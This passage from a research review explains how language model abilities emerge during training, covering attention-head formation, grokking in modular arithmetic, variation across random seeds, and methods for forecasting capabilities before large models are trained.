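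This restored most of the later checkpoint's performance. The earlier checkpoint could already do much of the remaining computation, but its heads attended to the wrong places. On the copying task, for example, two heads went from attending almost evenly across tokens to attending to the previous token and to the token to be copied. On the task with names, one head went from giving much of its attention to "John" to giving most of it to "Mary".

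No single head explained the jump. The team chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt used in the test, so the test shows that these patterns are enough to bring out the ability, not that the model always uses these heads. Across different copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 heads overlapped by 23 per cent on average, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance.

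### Why the right pattern is hard to find

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani's team also trained small transformers on two artificial tasks with a known correct pattern. In the first, the model reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 more. Each new bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular earlier bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The positions of those three bits are different for each output but stay fixed throughout training, and the model has to learn them.

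Under this rule, knowing only two of the three bits is no better than guessing, because the third can always reverse the answer. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped, and each drop came from the model learning the rule for one output bit. During one drop that the team examined closely, two attention heads changed together from spreading their attention almost evenly to attending to the right bits. With another random seed, the model learned the outputs in a different order and at different times.

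There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8 out of 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. The task got harder in roughly the same order. With 8 input bits, models learned it however many bits each output depended on. With 16, they struggled when each output depended on about half of them. With 32, they learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps except the two simplest cases, in which an output depends on one bit or on all of them. A sparse pattern, one that picks out a few positions among many, is therefore hard to learn when there are many possible patterns and a nearly correct one brings no reward, but not in every case.

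The second task tests the effect of text length alone. The model sees a row of coloured cells that changes step by step, with each cell's next colour determined by three neighbouring cells in the previous row. This rule is equally simple for rows of any length, but longer rows made the flat stretch longer and the eventual drop more abrupt. With 512 cells, which gives sequences of 8,192 tokens, the model made no progress in 10,000 training steps. If attention starts out roughly even, the three cells that matter get about 0.04 per cent of it near the end of such a sequence, so very little information about them gets through.

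The team then added a constant to the models' attention scores for the correct positions. On the row of cells, the flat stretch shrank to about 100 steps whatever the length. When each output depended on 8 of 16 bits, models that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps now solved the task in under 1,000. The main obstacle had been finding where to attend, and the transplant experiment suggests the same was true of the language models.

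Giving a network more heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so having more heads makes finding one more likely. This could explain why larger models acquire abilities earlier, but it remains a hypothesis. The correct positions are fixed in both artificial tasks, but an induction head has to find them from the content of the text, which may be a different kind of problem.

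### Progress before the score changes

In these experiments the loss on the training data drops suddenly. A different kind of jump happens long after that loss is close to zero. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks saw some entries of a table and had to fill in the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

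Power and colleagues' most dramatic example was a network learning the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training entries right in under 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do as well on the entries it had not seen. It showed almost no improvement on those before step 100,000. They called such late generalisation *grokking* and also found it for addition and other operations, mainly when the network had barely enough examples to generalise. With more examples, performance on the seen and unseen entries improved together.

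Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It quickly memorised them, but got the rest right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. By then it was adding numbers by rotation:

1. It turns each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. Adding 113 always gives a whole number of turns, so the numbers wrap round correctly.
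2. It combines the two angles with the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and the matching identity for the sine.
3. It scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct sum.

With only one value of *k*, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For example, with *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is off by 112/113 of a full turn and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores 1.4.

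The evidence that the network works this way is strong. A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in its output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased its loss, while removing every frequency except these five reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

Because they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They calculated the loss for two altered versions of the network's output, one keeping only the five frequencies and the other removing them. For the first 1,400 passes, removing the frequencies hardly affected the loss, because the network was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, performance on the training sums depended more and more on the five frequencies, and the loss for the version that kept only these began to fall. The ordinary training and test losses stayed flat during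 this period. The test loss dropped suddenly only afterwards, as the network shed what it had memorised.

The jump in the test score thus came at the end of a gradual change. A smoother measure shows the progress, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' examples, but here the measure tracks the mechanism that produces the ability, so it also explains the jump. The researchers could not have used it as a warning, however, because they had to study the finished network to learn which frequencies to measure. Nanda and colleagues write that they have no general way to predict when such a change will happen.

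Researchers have found related mechanisms in other tasks and networks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer learns modular multiplication by converting it into addition, much as people once multiplied with logarithm tables. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes grokking and similar periodic features in a network that generates images. Networks can also learn modular addition by a different algorithm, nicknamed "pizza", and can run several algorithms in parallel, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024). In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking outside arithmetic, on images, language and molecules, by changing the training conditions.

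### Tracing changes in larger models

Researchers can seldom work out a whole algorithm in larger language models, but they can follow particular attention heads through training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked such heads in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the task with John and Mary, heads that copy the correct name became strong between 2 and 8 billion tokens of training, when the ability appeared or just before. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the task any sooner, and those with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned it more slowly than some smaller ones. This differs from the trend Baherwani's team found below half a billion parameters. Because timing depends so much on the random seed, some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

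The attention heads that first carry out a computation don't always keep doing it. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models that each use about a billion parameters per token, and found that induction heads formed within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training. Only about a third of the heads that were in the induction circuit at that point or at the end of training were in it at both times. Tigges and colleagues likewise saw heads change roles while the overall algorithm stayed the same. The heads that explain how an ability first appeared may therefore differ from those that produce it in the finished model.

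A change in training data can also cause a jump. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows a one-billion-parameter model from OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, into its last stage of pretraining, where the data mixture changes. During that stage, accuracy rose from 2 to 37 per cent on addition and from 27 to 60 per cent on a set of easy science questions, probably because the new mixture contained more material like the tests. The model also came to rely much less on the circuit for choosing the right name when doing that task. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have mistaken the effect of the new data for a spontaneous change in the network.

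Larger networks also use more components for the same task. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, examined three fully trained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters as they sorted sentences into two classes using examples in the prompt. About ninety attention heads in the upper layers retrieved the matching label, and none had a large effect on the answer by itself. Gradual changes in so many heads would be harder to detect than the formation of one induction head.

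This research shows that some jumps have an identifiable cause inside the network and are not just products of the scoring. The evidence is strongest for copying, simple name-matching and modular addition, in models far smaller than today's leading ones. Answering an exam question or doing a long calculation probably requires combining many such operations. None of these studies traces the jumps in the 2022 survey to changes inside the models that showed them.

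## Why can the same recipe give models with different abilities?

Baherwani and colleagues found that some small Pythia models learned to copy a string of digits, while others trained with the same recipe but a different random seed never did. So a recipe does not always determine whether a model will have an ability at all. Researchers had seen the same problem years earlier in models with almost identical scores on ordinary tests.

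### Equal scores, different behaviour

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him". All the copies started from the same pretrained parameters and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting values of a small output layer. On new sentence pairs from the same source, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

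The team then tested the copies on sentence pairs where matching words gives the wrong answer. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On swaps like this, some copies got nothing right and the best got 66 per cent, while guessing would get 50. The copies agreed much more closely on most other kinds of altered sentence.

The 2023 paper *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* re-examines these copies and reports that those relying on grammar and those relying on matching words lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of parameter values with low loss, surrounded by values with higher loss. Gradient descent moves toward lower loss, so a model that has settled in one basin is unlikely to reach the other.

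In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on unseen examples from the training distribution. Similarly, a set of equations with more unknowns than equations has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer one.

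Some failures have a simpler cause, which is a misleading pattern in the training data. If doctors draw ink marks around suspicious spots, a network can learn to recognise skin cancer by the ink, and every network trained on those photographs should learn to do the same. When identically trained networks make different mistakes, the data do not determine which solution a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs gave almost no indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

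The team also pretrained BERT five times and trained 20 versions of each copy to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 models were about equally accurate. But when the researchers measured how strongly each model linked professions with women, the correlation with the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

### Two clusters of models

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that on some tasks the models fall into two groups, and they used this to explain sudden jumps with scale. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make longer sums feasible, they labelled each digit's position and had the models write the answer backwards, starting with the units. They varied either the number of layers or attention heads per layer, and trained 200 models with different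 seeds at each size.

None of the smallest networks could add the longer numbers, whatever the seed. At many larger sizes, the 200 models formed a low-scoring cluster and a high-scoring one, and more of the models were in the high-scoring cluster as network size increased.

Suppose that successful runs score 90 per cent, failed runs score 0, and the chance of success rises steadily with size:

| Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score |
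|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27 | 0 |
| 40% | 36 | 0 |
| 60% | 54 | 90 |
| 70% | 63 | 90 |

The mean rises from 27 to 63 in proportion to the chance of success. The typical run jumps from 0 to 90 when that chance passes one half, although nothing else special happens at that point. A researcher who trains one model at the first size and one at the last will see a jump from 0 to 90 in 49 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.7) and no change in 42 per cent. In the remaining 9 per cent, the ability will seem to disappear as the model grows.

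The addition results followed this pattern. The most common accuracy rose sharply at a certain size, while the share of models scoring above 20 per cent, and the average score of those models, mostly rose gradually. Zhao and colleagues also drew scaling curves the usual way, with one seed number for all sizes. Some seeds gave a sudden jump and others an almost straight line. Using the same seed number does not link the models on a curve, because it gives networks of different sizes unrelated starting values.

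There was one real threshold, at three layers (or two heads per layer in the series that varied width), where highly successful runs abruptly appeared. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so someone who trained a single model at each size would probably have put the threshold too high.

A changing chance of success can also make average performance fall and then recover. In a second task, models learned to count from one number to another over short ranges and then had to do so over longer ones. As the networks got wider, the mean score over 250 seeds fell and then rose. Successful runs kept improving with width, so the dip came only from a temporary fall in the share of runs that succeeded. The same effect could explain the dips that Wei had pointed to in large language models, but so far the evidence for it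 comes from small networks.

### Do the clusters come from the scoring?

All-or-nothing scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues blamed for apparent jumps, could in principle also create two clusters. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each of 40 digits right, independently of the others, it gets 1.5 per cent of the sums right. At 99.9 per cent per digit, it gets 96 per cent right. Models whose accuracy per digit is spread smoothly between those two levels could therefore look like one group that fails and another that succeeds.

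To check this, Zhao and colleagues took the highest loss on any single token of each answer and averaged it over all the test sums. This measure changes continuously as the model's probabilities change. They used the highest loss in each answer because errors are rare, and averaging over the tokens would hide one bad digit among many good ones. The models still formed two clusters at the sizes where accuracy had shown two, so the scoring doesn't create the gap between the groups, though it may exaggerate it.

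### Retraining a language model 80 times

Pretraining a large language model hundreds of times costs too much, so the team used a substitute. They took the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an openly released Chinese model family, and replaced the parameters of its last attention layer and its output layer with random values. They then trained the whole model further on different mixtures of news text and practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They repeated this with 80 different sets of random values for each mixture.

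With 5 per cent practice questions, most models scored close to zero, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10 per cent, one cluster of models stayed near zero and another scored 25 per cent or more. With over 20 per cent, all 80 models scored at about the guessing level or better.

The clusters at 10 per cent also appeared in the loss on the test questions. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results depart from any single-peaked distribution, put the probability of so large a departure arising by chance below 0.001. At 5 per cent, the test loss showed groups that were not visible in the accuracies, because nearly all of those were close to zero. But the training loss formed one smooth peak, so a developer who watched only that number would not have seen the models splitting into groups.

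This is good evidence that a language model can acquire a skill on some seeds but not others, though the skill was modest. The better cluster began at the level of guessing, so the groups differed mainly in whether a model answered in the right format. The 80 models also shared almost all their pretrained parameters, and full pretraining runs might vary more or less. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reached the level of guessing or better on every seed with 10 per cent practice questions. However, it went through the data five times and the smaller model only twice, so its size may not fully explain the difference.

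In a third experiment, some models learned one of two rules and some learned the other. Zhao and colleagues built on *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) by training small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", a model must find the main verb. A model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions fitted both rules. The models also learned to copy statements, and only some of these contained clues to the correct rule.

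When 10 per cent of those statements had the helpful structure, some of the 80 models scored 0 on the deciding sentences and others scored 80 to 100 per cent. The mean score also rose sharply at that point, so the chance of success can change abruptly. At 90 per cent, three-layer networks all scored about 70 per cent, apparently because they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, but a few scored 0. The extra layers made each network more consistent but did not guarantee that it would learn the correct rule.

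### What the seed contributes

For models with 300 million parameters, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the random seed's effect on the starting parameters from its effect on the order of the data. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. These estimates are rough because there were only five runs of each kind, but either source alone seems to produce nearly as much variation as both together.

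The likely reason is that training amplifies tiny differences. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that, with every random choice held fixed, changing a single parameter by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows was enough to make training end in a different result. Small rounding differences between runs on parallel chips can therefore produce different models from the same seed.

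In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) describe each training run as one sample from a probability distribution over parameters, which is determined by the architecture and the optimisation process. The data also affect this distribution, as the Qwen experiment shows. A recipe without a seed therefore determines how likely a model is to have an ability, and the seed determines whether a particular model has it.

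Because results depend partly on the random seed, even someone who understood a recipe perfectly might only be able to say that a model trained with it has a 70 per cent chance of learning to add long numbers. Specifying the seed as well would complete the recipe but explain very little, because nothing about the number 93 makes it a better seed for learning addition than 94. An explanation can still show why the chance is 70 per cent rather than 30, and which changes would raise it. In the Qwen experiment, more practice questions brought the models from every seed up to the level that only some had reached before.

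### How much do fully pretrained models vary?

Complete pretraining runs look more uniform, at least on average scores. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new runs to each of the five smallest Pythia models. Accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two runs at 410 million parameters whose loss had spiked during training. Agreement on individual answers was lower, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Models with the same score often got different questions right, which a benchmark average does not show.

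Fehlauer and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with the same recipe. The models grew less alike as they began to use context, even though all of them were improving. The larger models later became more similar again, but the smallest ended training about as different from one another as they had started. Predictions of rare words varied most between models.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten copies of a model with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, changing only the starting parameters (*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, 2024). The standard deviation between copies was 0.6 points on MMLU and 0.4 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. This is weak evidence that starting parameters matter little, because training stopped before the copies had properly acquired the abilities on which they might have differed. They averaged 25.9 per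 cent on MMLU, barely above guessing, and 4.1 per cent on GSM8K. A single model with 13 billion parameters improved suddenly on MMLU after about 800 billion tokens, almost four times as much text. Without repeats of that run, nobody can tell whether models with other starting parameters would have improved at the same point.

How much results differ between training runs depends on the model and the test. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model each averaged between 54.0 and 54.5 per cent across a set of tasks. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports swings of 2 to 4 per cent on benchmarks for 1.3-billion-parameter models. Part of any such spread is luck with the particular test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of further training for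 each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller size, the 15 per cent of runs that scored best on one set of questions beat the average by only 0.09 points on another set. After removing this kind of luck, the estimated standard deviation between runs was 0.2 points for the smaller BERT and 2.1 for the larger, so larger models are not always more consistent.

Few full training runs are repeated, mainly because of cost. *Pythia* (2023), whose largest model had 12 billion parameters, estimated that 25 seeds per model would cost about 10 million dollars in compute, and trained one copy of each instead. Developers almost never repeat the full pretraining of a frontier model, so it is unknown how much abilities vary between runs at that scale. When a new model can do something its predecessor could not, one run of each is not enough to show whether the new recipe made the ability more likely or the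 new model had a luckier seed.

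## Can abilities be predicted before a large model is trained?

Before paying to train a frontier model, developers want to know what it will be able to do. They can roughly predict its loss from the scaling law, but a model can gain a particular skill with almost no change in its average loss.

### How sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a theory on this point in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that a model either has or lacks each one. They also assume that models learn quanta in order of usefulness and that larger models learn more of them. Finally, they take usefulness to follow a power law: the *k*th most useful skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/kᵃ⁺¹, where *a* is a positive number.

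If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, the excess loss (the loss above that of a perfect predictor) is proportional to the share of predictions that need a skill the model lacks. For a model with the first *n* skills, that share is the sum of the terms after the *n*th, which is roughly proportional to 1/nᵃ. The excess loss therefore falls as a power of the number of skills.

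If *a* = 1, the first skill accounts for 61 per cent of all uses. After 10 skills, 5.8 per cent of uses remain uncovered, and after 100, 0.6 per cent. Learning the 50th skill takes the model from failure to success on text that needs it, but lowers the uncovered share only from 1.23 to 1.20 per cent, which is too small a change to see on a graph of the loss.

Michaud and colleagues connect skills with scale by assuming that each skill takes up the same number of parameters. A network with ten times as many parameters then has room for ten times as many skills, and the excess loss falls as 1/Nᵃ, as in the scaling law. They also assume that a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill. Rare skills therefore require much more text, so the exponent for data is smaller, *a*/(*a* + 1).

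This relation between the two exponents does not fit measured values well. The corrected fit to Hoffmann's models gave an exponent of 0.35 for parameters, which implies 0.26 for data, but the fitted value for data was 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps too. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the exponents for parameters and steps are equal. The Domino model does not fully describe real scaling either.

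Michaud's team first tested the theory on artificial data. They trained small networks on 500 tasks, some of which appeared much more often than others. Each task had its own set of three bits out of 100, and the task was to determine whether an odd number of those three were 1. The average loss fell smoothly during training, but the loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for the more common tasks. This shows that many small drops can produce a smooth curve, though the team had designed the data to have the structure that the theory requires.

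The evidence from real text is weaker. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on single tokens, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most it fell across several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on many skills, but they admit that it might be simpler to suppose that learning is gradual. They also had only one model of each size, so an apparent jump could be due to the random seed.

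They then tried to identify the skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those for which the loss had similar slopes with respect to the model's parameters. One group contained tokens that continue a numbered sequence. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should fall as a power of their rank, with an exponent of about −1.08 based on the team's own fit to the Pythia losses. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This test is lenient because the exponent of 0.35 from Hoffmann's models would imply −1.35, which is also within the uncertainty.

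The theory suggests how a forecast might work. If researchers could estimate how often a skill helps to predict the training text, they could use its place in the list to work out how large a model has to be to learn it. Scores should rise suddenly on a test that depends on one skill, or on several close together in the list, and gradually on a test that draws on skills from all over the list. To estimate these frequencies for a real ability, such as writing a working program, researchers would first have to identify the skills it involves.

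### How skills combine

Many tasks need several skills at once. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) ask how quickly models get better at combining skills. One of their examples is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader needs grammar, an understanding of "because", and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations.

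Arora and Goyal make three assumptions. The first is that each piece of text requires a certain number of skills, drawn at random from a large set. The second is that multiple-choice questions, such as "Who feared violence?", can test whether a model understands the text, and that the average loss on these questions stays close to the excess loss on ordinary text. The third is the scaling law itself, which Michaud and colleagues try to derive. Arora and Goyal define competence as the share of relevant texts that a model understands, so skills do not have to be all-or-nothing.

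The random mixing of skills limits how far a model's mistakes can be concentrated on texts that need particular skills. A low average error therefore limits how many skills the model can fail at completely. Suppose that each text needs 16 skills and that a model misunderstands 10 per cent of texts. By Arora and Goyal's theorem, for at least 80 per cent of the skills, the model misunderstands no more than 25 per cent of the texts that need that skill.

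If a larger model misunderstands only 5 per cent of the texts and we join them in random pairs, it makes a mistake in at most 10 per cent of the joined texts. Each joined text needs 32 random skills, or 16 random pairs of skills, so the theorem gives the larger model the same guarantee for pairs of skills that the smaller one had for single skills. A tenfold increase in both parameters and data roughly halves the excess loss, so each such increase should double the number of skills that a model can handle together.

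Arora and Goyal illustrate this with 10,000 skills. If a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at single skills, one trained on 10 trillion should be good at most combinations of eight. There are about 10³² such combinations, counting different orders separately, so the training text can have included only a tiny fraction of them. On this account, lower loss should lead to good performance on new combinations. However, the proof allows for combinations in which the skills may come from unrelated texts placed side by side. Handling these is easier than solving one problem that needs all eight skills.

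The theory covers only text from the training distribution, and it can't be used to predict when a model will learn a specific skill. Overall loss might fall mainly because the model is getting better at predicting news text, while its mathematics stays the same. Forecasters therefore have to measure how scores on particular tests change with loss.

### How often scores follow the loss

In the simplest case, a test score follows a straight line when plotted against a transformed version of the loss, and a developer can extend the line to predict a larger model's score. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks from a 2024 study and found that only 18 (39 per cent) fitted such a line closely. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear line, or had no trend.

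This figure is the share of tasks with a simple trend, not the share of forecasts that come true. Some of the other tasks might follow a more complicated curve. Even so, a developer can't assume that results on a new test will follow a simple trend.

Small changes in the set-up also altered the trends. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, gave a clean curve in one study but an irregular one in another, which offered fewer answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses were too close together, but showed a trend in the other, which used a wider range of models.

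The relation between loss and test scores also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. When they measured loss on C4, both groups of models had the same scores at the same loss. When they measured it on program code, the models trained on C4 scored much higher at the same loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains more code, which lowers the loss on code without helping much on HellaSwag. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, measuring loss on code instead of C4 reversed which collection gave higher scores at the same loss.

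### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Some of this irregularity comes from the way multiple-choice tests work, according to Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If the three wrong options have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one wrong option has the whole remaining 0.6, it answers wrongly. A forecast of whether the model will answer correctly therefore has to predict how probability is divided among the wrong options, as well as how much the correct option gets.

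The team analysed five model families' results on twelve benchmarks, question by question. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, they first measured the log probability of the correct answer among everything the model might write next. Its correlation with training compute was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 1, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40 per cent. Scoring answers only as right or wrong reduced it further. The Brier score, although continuous, did not restore the correlation.

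Averaging over many questions doesn't fully solve the problem. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score may fall, rise or stay the same, depending on whether either option was close to beating the correct one. Schaeffer and Schoelkopf's team suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately for every question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, since larger models learn which kinds of answer are plausible. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, so it is unclear whether the forecasts would be accurate enough.

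### Forecasting from models that fail

The hardest case is a test on which every existing model scores at chance, because there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, get round this by training small models on the task itself. Like Du and colleagues, they look for the loss at which scores leave chance. As in the experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, practice lets weaker models succeed, and more practice moves the threshold further. Their method has four steps:

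1. Save checkpoints of a small model during pretraining and train each one further on different amounts of practice material.
2. For each amount *D*, estimate the threshold *T*, the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise.
3. Fit the formula T = k(log D)ᶜ + m, where *k*, *c* and *m* are constants.
4. Set *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The formula then gives the threshold for models that have had no practice.

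The team fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model from OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, and checked the results against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the real one. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed:

| Test | Compute of the first model above chance, as a multiple of the largest run used for the forecast |
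|---|---|
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 |

An error of 0.1 in the loss is about three times the difference between Gopher's and Chinchilla's. One of the GSM8K forecasts also failed, between two that succeeded. Still, these are real predictions of where a rise will begin, made from models that showed little or no sign of it. The team also correctly predicted which of two versions of OpenLLaMA, trained on different data, would start to beat chance on MMLU at the higher loss.

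Snell and colleagues made one forecast that they could not check. Meta's Llama 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16 per cent of APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The researchers predicted that a model trained the same way would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They don't know why practice on examples moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that pretraining would have brought about later, or reveal knowledge the model already has. The method may also work less well for tasks that combine many skills, where a little practice might not help.

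Another approach is to look for rare successes. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) introduces PassUntil, a method that estimates a model's chance of success by drawing many answers from it. With enough attempts, researchers can distinguish a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries from one that succeeds once in 100,000. They can then see a trend among models that all score zero on an ordinary test. This trend followed a regular law on some tasks, but on others success rose faster and faster as models grew, so a forecast based on the standard law would have been too low.

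Researchers can also make the task easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), models get hints that give varying amounts of help with each problem. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that score near zero without any. A formula that combines the amount of help with model size predicts how well the largest model will do without hints. Its median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law fitted to scores without hints.

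*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* feeds expert-written solutions to the model and records measures at each token, such as the probability the model gave to the expert's next token and how uncertain its prediction was. A model that can't solve a problem on its own may still predict the right next step when given the previous ones. Combining ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 proxy metrics, all from a single pass through the text.

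A combination of these metrics ranked 18 models on six difficult tests with an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.36 for loss on general text. The researchers chose the combination using scores on four of the tests and checked it on the other two, repeating this for every possible split. A single metric chosen the same way reached 0.54. In a separate experiment, they used very small models to rank 25 sets of training data for a model with a billion parameters. These rankings were as accurate as those from ordinary tests on small models and took about 10,000 times less compute. Ranking is easier than predicting a score, because a developer can know which of two data sets is better without knowing whether either will produce a model that solves the problem. The metrics also helped to predict scores later in a training run, when it had used up to 18 times as much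 compute, with about half the error of other methods.

### How small can the test models be?

All these methods save money only if small models behave enough like large ones. Researchers had often concluded that models below 100 million parameters were too erratic. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that the cause was mostly poor tuning. The team fitted a scaling law for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings (such as the learning rate) at each model size, no law was visible. With 16 they could not estimate it reliably, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

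Small models need more tuning because fewer settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen settings gave a loss close to the best possible, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. The chance that four random tries include a good setting is therefore 28 per cent at the smaller size and 73 per cent at the larger. A researcher who makes four tries at every size will often underestimate how well the smallest models can perform, which bends the curve relating performance to size.

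A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one graphics processor, so even 256 training runs are feasible. But the largest test model was still tiny by current standards, and the team warns that small errors in the fitted curve grow as researchers extend it further. They recommend such experiments more for comparing designs than for predicting exact losses. They also have to assume that the training data stay the same to infer abilities from the loss.

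### Forecasts made during training

Forecasts from smaller models cannot account for the effect of the random seed on a large model's training run, but early checkpoints can show how that run is going.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small network to forecast the scores of other networks. It learned from 144 published training runs. For each forecast, it used the scores from the first 20 per cent of a run and the probabilities that the model gave to 256,000 single words. Its mean error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve based on average loss, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future loss. The network also predicted ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of the results, and these contained 77.6 per cent. It worked on new random seeds and on model families that were not in its training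 data. On those new families, the S-shaped curve's error was about four times as large as on familiar ones.

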